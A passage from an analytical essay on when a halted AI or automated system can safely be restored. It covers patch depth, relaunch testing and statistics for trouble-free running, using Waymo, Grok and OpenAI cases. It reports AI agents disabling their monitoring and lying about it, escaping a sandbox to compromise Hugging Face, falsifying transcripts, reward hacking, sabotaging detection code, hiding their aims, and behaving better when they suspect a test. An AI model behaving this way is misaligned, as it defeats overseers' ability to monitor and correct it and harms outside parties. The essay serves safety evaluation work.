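Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning. They hypothesise that training rewarded models for finishing tasks, and so favoured reasoning towards whatever conclusion let them continue. The one-sided arguments support this hypothesis, but the researchers describe their evidence as relatively indirect because they lacked information about how Anthropic had trained the model. They also had to rely heavily on the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, and nobody knows how to verify either.

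In the same replay, five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI often attacked when they said that attacking would harm real people. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack, but the researchers think this may be partly because it more often suspected that its conduct was being tested. That suspicion also makes it harder to use such replays to decide whether a changed model is ready to return.

Because the training cause is unsettled, a case for using such a model again has to rest largely on containment. Cutting off internet access, like the 787's enclosure, works regardless of the underlying cause, in this case whatever led the model to attack a stranger's project. Monitoring the model's reasoning is less independent of that cause. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding, from a similar incident, that one of its monitors would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's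 reasoning made it look justified. The fault that led to the attack could therefore also have caused the monitor to miss it. Many agents need the internet to be useful, so their operators cannot simply cut off access.

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two incidents in October 2026, about which OpenAI was more cautious than AECL had been about its own. In one, an agent carrying out a repair turned off automatic alerts to the company's security team. Its reason was an earlier instruction not to send messages, which had been given for a search of chat history. In the other, an agent moving a program removed the program's link to a monitoring system to match a reference version, then falsely told the user that it had not removed the link.

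OpenAI left the cause open, though it could have concluded from those descriptions that the agents had misread their instructions. It suggested that the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but said that it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation". It is developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring, and is making the monitoring harder to disable. The second measure is useful whichever explanation is right. A clearer instruction about messages would help only if misreading was the whole problem, and misreading would not explain the false denial.

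### Is there a root cause at all?

Leveson and Turner argue that most accidents come from complex interactions between components and activities, and that "to attribute a single cause to an accident is usually a serious mistake". They list poor software engineering and a design that relied on software for safety as factors in the Therac-25 accidents. The programming error that injured the patients in Tyler was also present in the Therac-20. In the Therac-20 it only blew fuses, because separate circuits kept the beam from turning on. Whether the error was "the cause" of the deaths therefore depends on whether one treats the Therac-25's lack of such circuits as a background condition.

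The practical reply is that somebody has to decide when the system can go back into service, and an open-ended list of contributing factors gives them no point at which to decide. Such a list can also spread responsibility so widely that nobody has to repair anything. The NRC's restart criteria after Salem require reviewers to establish a root cause, and a plant that cannot do so must undergo an independent assessment. Particular faults also matter, as AECL kept denying that the Therac-25 could overdose anyone until Hager showed exactly how to make it happen.

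Both sides can be right if some repairs require finding the cause but finding it is not enough to justify restoration. Before relying on a diagnosis, operators should be able to make the failure appear and disappear by changing the suspected cause. AECL never managed to do this with the microswitch. Operators should also check the diagnosis against every similar incident, including those they had attributed to other causes, and ask what allowed the fault to affect anyone. Hager's discovery conclusively passed the first test, but AECL still had not explained the Hamilton accident, and its machine still had no independent means of stopping the beam.

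## Patches that remove the symptom

The quickest repairs to an AI system change what surrounds the model and leave in place the tendency that made it misbehave. This can be enough if the patch reliably keeps the behaviour from reaching anyone it could harm. But operators may see the behaviour stop, assume they have removed its source, and use the system in situations the patch does not cover.

### Five depths of repair

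| Patch | What it changes | Usual time to ship | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited system instructions | The text the model receives with each request | Minutes to hours | The whole trained model, which may behave as before if the instruction goes missing |
| Output filter | Which outputs reach the user or take effect | Hours for a simple rule, weeks for a trained one | The tendency to produce those outputs, and any route around the filter |
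| Usage limit | Who may use the system, how much and for what | Minutes to days | The same behaviour for everyone still allowed in |
| Fine-tuning on the failure | The model itself, through extra training on examples of better behaviour | Days to weeks | Possibly the same behaviour in situations unlike the examples |
| Retraining with a changed reward | The scoring that encouraged the behaviour during training | Weeks to months, sometimes only in the next model | Habits that the model picks up from other rewards or from old training data |

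OpenAI tried several such patches on a harmless fault. After it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, its chatbot, ChatGPT, used the word "goblin" 175 per cent more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to "Nerdy", an optional personality that accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin". In training, the score meant to encourage that personality had tended to be higher for answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit then spread to answers given without the personality.

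OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but it had already begun training GPT-5.5. That model was never offered with the personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor, so OpenAI added a line to its instructions in Codex, the company's coding tool, to suppress the mentions. OpenAI also published a command that removes the line, which lets users restore the mentions because the habit is still in the model.

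If the habit were dangerous, safety would depend on the model receiving and following that line every time. Neither is certain. A software update accidentally changed Grok's instructions in July 2025, and OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks.

A shallow patch is sometimes better than a deeper one. Engineers can inspect a filter and test it separately, whereas retraining can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change. It often makes sense to ship a shallow patch within hours and work on a deeper one afterwards, as long as operators restore the system only for uses that the shallow patch covers.

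### Waymo and the school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus showing its stop signals. In autumn 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary, repeatedly broke this rule in Austin. Some slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October after a similar incident in Atlanta.

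Waymo explained the fault in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had a feature to keep cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. An update that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. As a result, the software sometimes calculated that a car stopped for a school bus was in the bus's way, and moved the car on. Engineers found this in October and wrote a fix that prioritized staying stopped over clearing the road. Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

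Waymo's repair matched a specific diagnosis, and on 5 November it assured Austin's school district that updates were in place to resolve the problem. The district replied on 20 November, in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), that it had recorded 19 illegal passes of school buses since the start of the school year, five of them after that assurance. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets from 5.20 to 9.30 am and from 3 to 7 pm until it had better software.

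Four days later, NHTSA official Topka asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) whether it had stopped operating at those times or planned to. Waymo declined to suspend service because it believed its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo never halted its cars, so this was not a restoration, but it relied on a patch to keep them on the road just as an operator relies on one to return a system to service.

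Waymo only began installing the fix on 5 November, so cars with the old software may have committed some of the five violations, which makes them weaker evidence against the fix. But that start date also means Waymo gave its assurance before most of the fleet could have had the fix.

The fix may have made violations less frequent, but it did not end them, and the later ones are harder to explain away. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for four hours of tests with two cars. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, in School Transportation News, quotes the district's transport director as saying there were "another two or three violations" afterwards. By mid-January 2026 the district's total had reached 24. The district had recorded about 1.5 violations a week before its November letter, and it recorded five in the eight weeks after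 the letter, some of which were holidays.

At least one of these later cases seems to have had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident in Austin on the morning of 12 January. A Waymo car correctly stopped for a bus and sent a human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. The November fix was meant to stop the software from moving a car out of a bus's way, and it could not correct a person's wrong answer. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, which is relevant to comparing Waymo's cars with other traffic but not to whether the repair worked.

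On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, noting that most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) gives the number of vehicles covered as 2,895. The rate of incidents could still have fallen after the fix, because the faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months beforehand, while reports could accumulate for almost a year afterwards.

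St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. Schools were on holiday for part of that time, and a violation can lead to a citation only if someone records it. If the problem is gone, Waymo took about four months longer to fix it than it told the school district in November.

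### Grok's image tool

Waymo at least repaired the software that made the decision, whereas X and xAI mostly announced limits on who could use Grok's image tool and where its output could appear after it caused a scandal in January 2026. Users had been asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs or put them in sexual poses. Separate analyses by The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate found at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women from late December and January, according to ProPakistani's *Grok is Now Unbanned in Indonesia But On One Condition* (2026).

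X restricted image generation to paying users on 9 January. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day and Malaysia the day after, because their regulators thought the existing controls were not working (Fortune, 2026). On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer generate sexualised images in public posts on X, and that further restrictions would apply in places where such images were illegal. The Philippines blocked Grok two days later.

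Nine Reuters reporters in the US and the UK tested Grok after the announcement, using clothed photographs of themselves and one another. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 prompts between 14 and 16 January. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned it that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had told it they would use the image to degrade the person. They also ran near-identical prompts through ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, which all refused every time.

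In a second round on 27 and 28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts. Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate came from a change to the system or from chance. If nothing had changed, a difference at least that large would occur about one time in ten.

The restrictions stopped Grok's public account from producing the same flood of images, but most requests made in private still succeeded. Desmarais (2026) reported a separate analysis of content from mid-January, which found that an overwhelming majority of what users generated with Grok depicted nudity or sexual activity. This is weaker evidence than the Reuters tests, since such content need not involve a real person or a lack of consent.

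The three countries soon lifted their blocks, on different grounds:

- **The Philippines** lifted its block on 21 January, after five days. A deputy director of its cybercrime centre said, "We checked the safeguards that xAI has put in place, and we are satisfied," according to ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026).
- **Malaysia** followed within days. Its regulator met representatives of X on 21 January and cited "confirmation" that the platform had put additional safety measures in place. Earlier in the month it had rejected the companies' replies to two formal notices as insufficient, as Fortune reported.
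- **Indonesia** announced on 1 February that it was restoring access "conditionally". The News reported that X had given a written commitment to specific improvements, and that the ministry would go on supervising the service.

Indonesia had the weakest grounds because it relied on a promise of repairs, which did not show that any had been made. Continued supervision could limit the damage if X broke that promise, but it could not show beforehand that the tool was safe. The Philippines and Malaysia had better grounds because they relied on safeguards they believed were already in place, but existing safeguards can still fail most of the time, as they did for Reuters.

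The Reuters results don't show what Grok would have done in Southeast Asia, where X may have applied stricter limits. But the tests needed only a few people and some photographs. Officials in Manila, Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta could have run them from their own countries and counted the failures before lifting the blocks.

### Training that fixes one setting and not another

Retraining can also remove bad behaviour in one setting and leave it in another, so it is not necessarily a safer basis for restoration than a filter or a limit, even though it changes the model itself. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported a clear case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025).

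Reward hacking means earning a high score on a training task without doing what the task was for, for instance by making a program exit before its tests can fail. The researchers gave a model documents describing such tricks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real Anthropic coding tasks that they knew it could cheat on. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

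The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers had it work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time. When they asked about its goals, roughly half of its responses included private reasoning about hiding its real aims behind a reassuring answer.

The researchers then applied standard safety training, which rewards the kind of answers people prefer, using prompts that resembled ordinary chats. Afterwards the model behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned in agentic tasks, where it used tools and took many steps on its own. If an operator had patched a coding agent this way and checked it only with chat questions, the agent would have appeared to recover, because neither the training nor the test included agentic tasks.

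In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that a repaired model can still misbehave after a much smaller change than the one from chatting to acting. Earlier research had shown that if developers fine-tune a model to write insecure code, it may also start praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on insecure code, then tried to repair them with up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The repaired models could pass the standard questions. But even after all 10,000 examples, they gave misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues associated with code, such as an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

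The researchers also mixed the good and bad examples in a single round of training, as might happen if some harmful material slipped into a developer's data. When insecure code made up 20 per cent of the mix, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both looked almost entirely aligned on ordinary questions. When the researchers asked the same questions with the coding format, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2 per cent of the time.

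The cue does not have to be technical. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes in which the fish dishes, 20 per cent of the total, contained poison. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user mentioned being bored on a road trip.

These experiments are small, and they are artificial because the researchers deliberately trained the bad behaviour in. The repairs did reduce misbehaviour, even when the cue was present. Still, the experiments show why an incident can recur after a patch that passed its tests. Operators may not know which features of the original situation the model associates with the behaviour, so they may not know which ones to include in a test.

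Removing the bad examples before training may not be enough either. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes models trained on records of work by an AI agent that had been instructed to act harmfully. The researchers filtered out the harmful actions before training, but the models still became misaligned. The researchers think the tendency was spread through the remaining data, perhaps in the choice of words or the order of steps, though they did not establish which.

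Penalising the visible signs of misbehaviour can also teach a model to hide it. The review *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists concealment of intent among the behaviours that can survive later safety training.

### How often ordinary fixes fail

Faulty fixes are common even in software that engineers can read line by line. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) examined fixes to large operating systems, including Linux and a commercial system developed over 12 years. At least 14.8 to 24.4 per cent of the sampled fixes for bugs found after release were incorrect and affected users.

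Fixes for concurrency bugs were wrong most often, with 39 per cent incorrect. These bugs depend on the timing of operations that run at the same time, as the Therac-25 fault at Tyler did. Developers who had never worked on the relevant files wrote 27 per cent of the incorrect fixes, so lack of familiarity seems to have contributed.

Operators can use these figures as a starting point until they have evidence about a particular patch. Suppose they put the chance that it is faulty at 20 per cent, and their test catches 70 per cent of faulty patches and passes every sound one. A pass then lowers that chance to about 7 per cent, which is easily low enough for a chatbot with an odd vocabulary but far too high for an agent that attacks strangers' computers.

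The true starting figure for AI models could be higher or lower. The comparison fits filters and permissions better than retraining, because nobody can read a model's learned values the way they can read code. But developers can run a retrained model thousands of times before release, which gives them more chances to catch a bad repair.

### Repairs that carried over

Some repairs based on past failures seem to work beyond the tests. In 2026, OpenAI paused internal access to a long-running model and built new tests from its failures. OpenAI reports that improving the model's performance on those tests led to safer behaviour in actual use. MacDiarmid and colleagues found the opposite with chat-style training. A plausible reason for the difference is that OpenAI drew its tests from the kind of work in which the model had failed.

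One of OpenAI's repairs also addressed a likely cause. Its models were losing track of instructions on long tasks, so the company trained the models to remember them, and the resulting model stayed aligned for longer. But OpenAI strengthened its monitoring at the same time and gave no figures for the improvement in use, so it is hard to tell how much the model's own tendencies had changed.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also found remedies that worked better than chat-style training. One was to use more varied safety training that went beyond chats. Another, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable in that setting. This reduced the wider misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, even though the model still cheated almost every time it could. The idea is that a model which has permission to cheat does not learn to treat itself as a wrongdoer.

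Inoculation prompting has the same weakness as the other repairs. Dubiński and colleagues found that it could eliminate misalignment on standard questions but leave it in response to prompts that resembled the inoculation text, even those with the opposite meaning. The problem shrank but did not disappear when the model trained on its own outputs or on examples that included reasoning, which is closer to how companies train their leading models.

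A repair that works at first may also stop working if the developer keeps training the model. Anthropic had AI agents devise retraining methods for ten alignment failures and considered the results an early positive sign, but it had not tested whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Until somebody tests this, a company that repairs a model and then trains it further should check for the original fault again before each release.

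## What tests before a relaunch can show

Operators usually test a patched system before restoring it, and an obvious test is to put it back in the situation where it failed. OpenAI did this in mid-2026 with an internal model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. OpenAI reported on 20 July that during limited internal use the model had taken unauthorised actions, some of which breached its technical restrictions. The company's existing tests had missed this behaviour, and it paused access.

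OpenAI made tests from the incidents and retrained the model, then added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions and can pause the session until the user has checked it. Before restoring limited access, it ran the model with the new safeguards on in a small set of reconstructions of situations where the model had misbehaved. Many people in AI safety praised the company for pausing a valuable system and publishing the details, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s maths-cracking AI kept escaping its sandbox, so it pulled the plug*, though the policy analyst Nathan Calvin found the calm tone out of place.

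### OpenAI's case for restoring the model

The replays mainly tested the monitor. OpenAI reported that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the model's misaligned actions, those its users or developers didn't want. So the model still misbehaved in at least some replays, and the case for restoring it depended largely on containment. Containment can be enough, as it was for the Boeing 787, but only if the monitor is good.

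Even a small set of replays can show that a monitor works on some of the situations that caused trouble. OpenAI did not say how many situations it replayed, how it chose them or how often it ran each one. The number of runs matters because even Mythos 5 went out of bounds in only 9 of its 43 runs at UK AISI, by Anthropic's count. At that rate, an unrepaired model would get through one replay cleanly about four times in five, and would get through five in a row about three times in ten. It would take 13 runs to bring its chance of getting through all of them cleanly below one in twenty.

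OpenAI cautioned that the model would not necessarily take the same misaligned action in a replay, because its behaviour is partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect. This weakens the comparison between the old and new safeguards. If the model did something different in the replay, the monitor may have caught it because it was easier to spot. A reviewer could ask OpenAI to run the monitor over the original records, in which the actions are fixed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a similar check for a different incident and reports that the company's automatic reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Replays are still necessary, because a record can't show what a model would do after a monitor interrupted it.

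OpenAI judged everything the safeguards missed to be of low severity. In one miss, the model issued a command to kill every process it was allowed to kill on the machine it was using, but the command timed out and did nothing. In another, the model tried and failed to log in to other employees' machines for no good reason. "Low severity" is a fair description of the damage, but more doubtful as a description of what the model attempted. A reviewer would want people who had not built the monitor to rate each miss by what would have happened if the model's action had succeeded.

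The reviewer would also ask how OpenAI found the misses. If it used a second automated monitor, both monitors could have overlooked the same serious action. In separate work on models that cheat in tests, UK AISI checked its monitor against examples people had identified by hand, but still treated the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

Finally, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it began restoring access. This evidence comes from real use, which no replay fully imitates. But OpenAI did not say how much work the model had done in that time, and it was probably relying on the same monitor to notice trouble. It was also adjusting the safeguards, which had been deliberately conservative at first, to interrupt people less. It intended not to weaken them, but a reviewer would want the replays repeated on the adjusted version.

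This evidence is reasonable support for restoring limited, monitored use by OpenAI's own staff, as OpenAI did, but it would have been poor support for a public release. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published, so outsiders cannot tell whether the restoration was premature.

### The Hugging Face incident

During a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, AI agents using OpenAI's models got out of their isolated environment from 8 July onwards. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected its models to the intrusion on 20 July, the day it published this account, and disclosed its involvement on 21 July. It had therefore begun restoring the long-running model before it knew about the intrusion, and probably before the intrusion started.

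OpenAI has not said that the restored long-running model took part in the intrusion. It attributes it mainly to a research prototype that it never meant to release, with a smaller role for another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, use OpenAI's term for the prototype, a "highly-persistent internal model". This resembles the description of the long-running model but does not establish that they are the same. OpenAI (2026) said it had intentionally left the long-running model's new safeguards off during ExploitGym to measure what the models could do. The trouble-free weeks in ordinary internal use are therefore no evidence about how models behaved in such tests.

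One restoration during the incident failed within about a day. Agents had taken over a server that supplied them with software packages, and OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July. Engineers revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The next day agents reached the internet through a different weakness. A test of the blocked weaknesses would probably have passed on 7 July, but the agents no longer needed them. OpenAI also records that an internal team had seen agents leaving each other messages and gaining forbidden internet access in late May. As at Salem, the warning did not get through to the people who needed it, in this case the leaders of the July response.

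### Tests made from known failures

Tests based on real incidents cover failures that the system is known to have had, but they stop being independent evidence once engineers train the model on them. A high score may then mean that the model has learned a general lesson, such as asking before it touches other people's files, or only how to handle those particular cases. The scores alone can't show which. OpenAI's evidence that some of the lesson carried over to other cases came from safer behaviour in actual use.

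A test can stop being an independent check even if the model never trains on it, because engineers may use it to choose between repairs. Suppose they try 20 repairs, none of which works, and each faulty model has a 10 per cent chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is about 88 per cent. If the engineers pick that one and report its score, the repair will appear to have worked.

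The usual remedy is to hold back some tests and not use them for training or for choosing between repairs. For incident tests, it makes sense to hold back whole incidents. If engineers write ten versions of one incident, train the model on eight and hold back two, it may pass those two because it has learned details that all ten share. Dubiński and colleagues found that such details, even the format of an answer, can determine whether a repaired model misbehaves.

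When there are only a few incidents, holding some back for testing leaves engineers with less to learn from. One alternative is to write new tests after training has finished. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two such tests of GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September. In one, the model received a warning or was denied access partway through a task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to find a way past this in 64 per cent of runs, and Astra in 19 per cent. In the other, an automatic reviewer had just blocked an action. Sol tried to get round the decision in 5 per cent of runs, and Astra in none.

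OpenAI also built a test from the Hugging Face incident. It took the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second route to the answer in a neighbouring system that the model had no permission to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system 55.4 per cent of the time, and Astra never attacked it. OpenAI said it had not created training exercises to target this test, although its training penalised cheating in general. It cautioned that a score of zero did not show that Astra would respect every limit, since the test covered only two planted services.

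Results from UK AISI in the same system card justify that caution, because they show behavior that a company would have missed if it had relied only on its own test of its own incident. The institute built a fully simulated test from recent cases in which models had tried to get malicious code into real software projects. Astra took such malicious actions in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out.

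Monitors also need held-back tests. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI estimated that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. But during the investigation, OpenAI had used hindsight to improve its monitoring's detection of the kinds of behaviour involved. If the estimate includes those improvements, it is a weak guide to how soon the monitor would detect unfamiliar behaviour.

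Incident tests are also limited to the incidents that operators have found. In July 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of hacking tests and identified three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of records and that the company found a fourth case among them in August. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious. A relaunch test built in July could not have included the fourth case. The records may also be wrong. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined.

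### When a model suspects a test

A held-back test is still weak evidence if the model behaves better because it recognises the test. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

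A model that considers whether it is being tested may not behave differently as a result, but if it does, the effect on the test could be large. For the hypothetical patch with a 20 per cent chance of being faulty, a pass lowered that chance to about 7 per cent. If a faulty model recognises the test half the time, and always behaves well when it does, a pass lowers the chance only to about 14 per cent. If it recognises the test 96 per cent of the time, operators learn almost nothing from a pass, because the chance is still 19.5 per cent.

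In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the researcher peralice (2026) added one line to a task to tell the model that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. If they hold up, a low rate of cheating in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour outside tests for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1.

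Developers report how common test awareness is more often than how much it changes a model's behaviour. Anthropic reported that in 43 per cent of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity suggested that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

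OpenAI's system card for Astra treats the model's awareness of being evaluated as a limit on its test results. OpenAI says that when a model reasons about how somebody will grade or monitor it, the test can be treated much like one the model saw during training. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short time it had for testing, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

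OpenAI had better evidence from a much larger replay test. It took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had Astra and Sol each produce a new last step while another model simulated the tools. Its monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. To check realism, OpenAI showed a model pairs of records, one real and one replayed with Astra, and asked it to pick the real one. The model wrongly chose the replay 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the two were indistinguishable.

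Astra voiced awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of these replays, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. When OpenAI counted only the tasks in which neither model had voiced such awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol, so voiced awareness does not explain the improvement. Astra might also have suspected a test without saying so, which could explain part of the improvement. OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, so the absence of any mention of a test is weaker evidence that Astra did not suspect one.

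A model's awareness that it is being tested weakens a pass as evidence more than it weakens a failure. A model may misbehave in a simulation because it thinks nothing there is real, and UK AISI did not know how far this explained Astra's attacks. But Mythos 5 had attacked real people while calling them simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment, even if the model says it believes the situation is simulated.

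### A more informative relaunch test

Suppose the operators of the agent that deleted files outside its task have records of ten such incidents. They could give six to the engineers repairing it and four to someone outside the team, who would not show them to the engineers. Before anyone sees a result, the operators would set the number of test runs and the failure rate at which they would refuse to restore the agent.

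The tester would start each replay from a saved state just before the deletion and run the old version first, to check that the replay can reveal the fault. When Järviniemi and colleagues started from such a late point, Mythos 5 continued its attack in all 25 runs, so any improvement would have been easy to see. If the old agent deletes files in only 2 of 25 runs, a clean result from the new one is weak evidence that the fault is fixed. Late starts can also miss changes in what the agent does before that point, so some replays should begin at the start of the task.

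The repaired agent should then go through the same replays with the monitor off, while people count every attempted deletion, including those that fail. The tester would then repeat the runs with the monitor on and with exactly the instructions and permissions that users will have. The two results should be kept separate because the set-up can greatly affect behavior. OpenAI found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it used ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. An agent that is safe only in the set-up used in the second test should be halted if that set-up changes.

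The tester could estimate how much awareness of being tested affects the agent by telling it in half the runs that it is in a test. If it deletes far fewer files in those runs, the operators should discount its good behaviour in other tests. Equal results are harder to interpret, because an agent that suspects a test in every run would also produce them. The operators could therefore add a trial on real work in which the agent requests deletions as usual but software holds each one until a person approves it.

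The four held-back incidents remain useful only while the engineers know nothing about them. If the agent fails one and the engineers use its details to repair the agent, that incident becomes another training example, and the tester needs a new one for the next attempt.

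## How much trouble-free running is enough

A relaunch test covers a limited number of situations, so operators often also want to see a patched system run for a while without trouble. During a halt, they can observe it in simulated use or in sessions with the company's own staff or a small group of outside users. How many trouble-free sessions they need depends mainly on how often the system failed before and how much harm another failure would do.

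### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a proportion p of its sessions, and each session is independent of the others. The chance of n clean sessions in a row is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−np) when p is small. Operators can find the failure rate above which their clean record would have less than a 5 per cent chance of occurring by solving e^(−np) = 0.05, which gives np ≈ 3. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after n clean sessions is therefore about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

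If an AI system used to fail once in 10,000 sessions, its operators need about 30,000 clean sessions to rule out the old rate. A clean run of 10,000 is weak evidence of a repair, because an unrepaired system would produce one 37 per cent of the time. Even 30,000 clean sessions don't show that the fault is gone, because a system that now fails once in 30,000 sessions would also complete them without a failure 37 per cent of the time.

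Operators rarely know the old failure rate this well. If they have seen a single failure in 10,000 sessions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 1,800 to one in 400,000. At one in 400,000, the system would probably have run another 30,000 sessions without failing, even if nobody had repaired it.

### Adding what the operators believe about the patch

The rule of three takes no account of the patch. Suppose the operators think there is a 70 per cent chance that it removed the fault completely and a 30 per cent chance that it did nothing. If it worked, 10,000 clean sessions were certain. If it did nothing, they had a chance of 0.37. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the patch did nothing is now

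(0.3 × 0.37) / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.37) ≈ 0.14, or 14 per cent.

After 30,000 clean sessions, 0.05 takes the place of 0.37, and the answer falls to about 2 per cent.

Whether a 14 per cent chance that the patch did nothing is low enough depends on the stakes. Suppose the system handles 10,000 sessions a day and would fail about once a day if the patch did nothing. The expected daily loss is then 14 per cent of the loss from one failure. Restoring the system is worthwhile if this is less than the benefit of having it for a day, so the loss from one failure must be less than about 7 days' benefit. The limit is about 3 days' benefit with no clean sessions and about 48 after 30,000.

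The loss has to include harm to people outside the company. An operator that weighs its own revenue against only its own losses will restore the system too early whenever others bear most of the damage.

This rule also compares one day of running with one day of waiting, ignoring that the operators can halt the system again. If they would notice a failure and halt the system immediately, a useless patch would cause one failure in total rather than one a day. That makes it easier to justify restoring a system whose failures are minor and easy to notice.

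### When the new run ends in another failure

If the software fails during the clean run, engineers find and repair the fault, and then a new run begins. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, worked out how long that next run should be. The question arose over the software in a nuclear reactor's protection system. The utility had offered to show that the software would fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor has to shut down). An assessor who starts with no opinion about the failure rate needs to see 4,602 demands without a failure to be 99 per cent confident of this.

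One proposal was that after a failure and a repair, the system should take the same test again. This gave no weight to the failure, though it looked cautious because it also gave no credit for the clean demands before it. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 demands would pass such a test about once in 100 attempts, so with enough attempts it would pass without being repaired.

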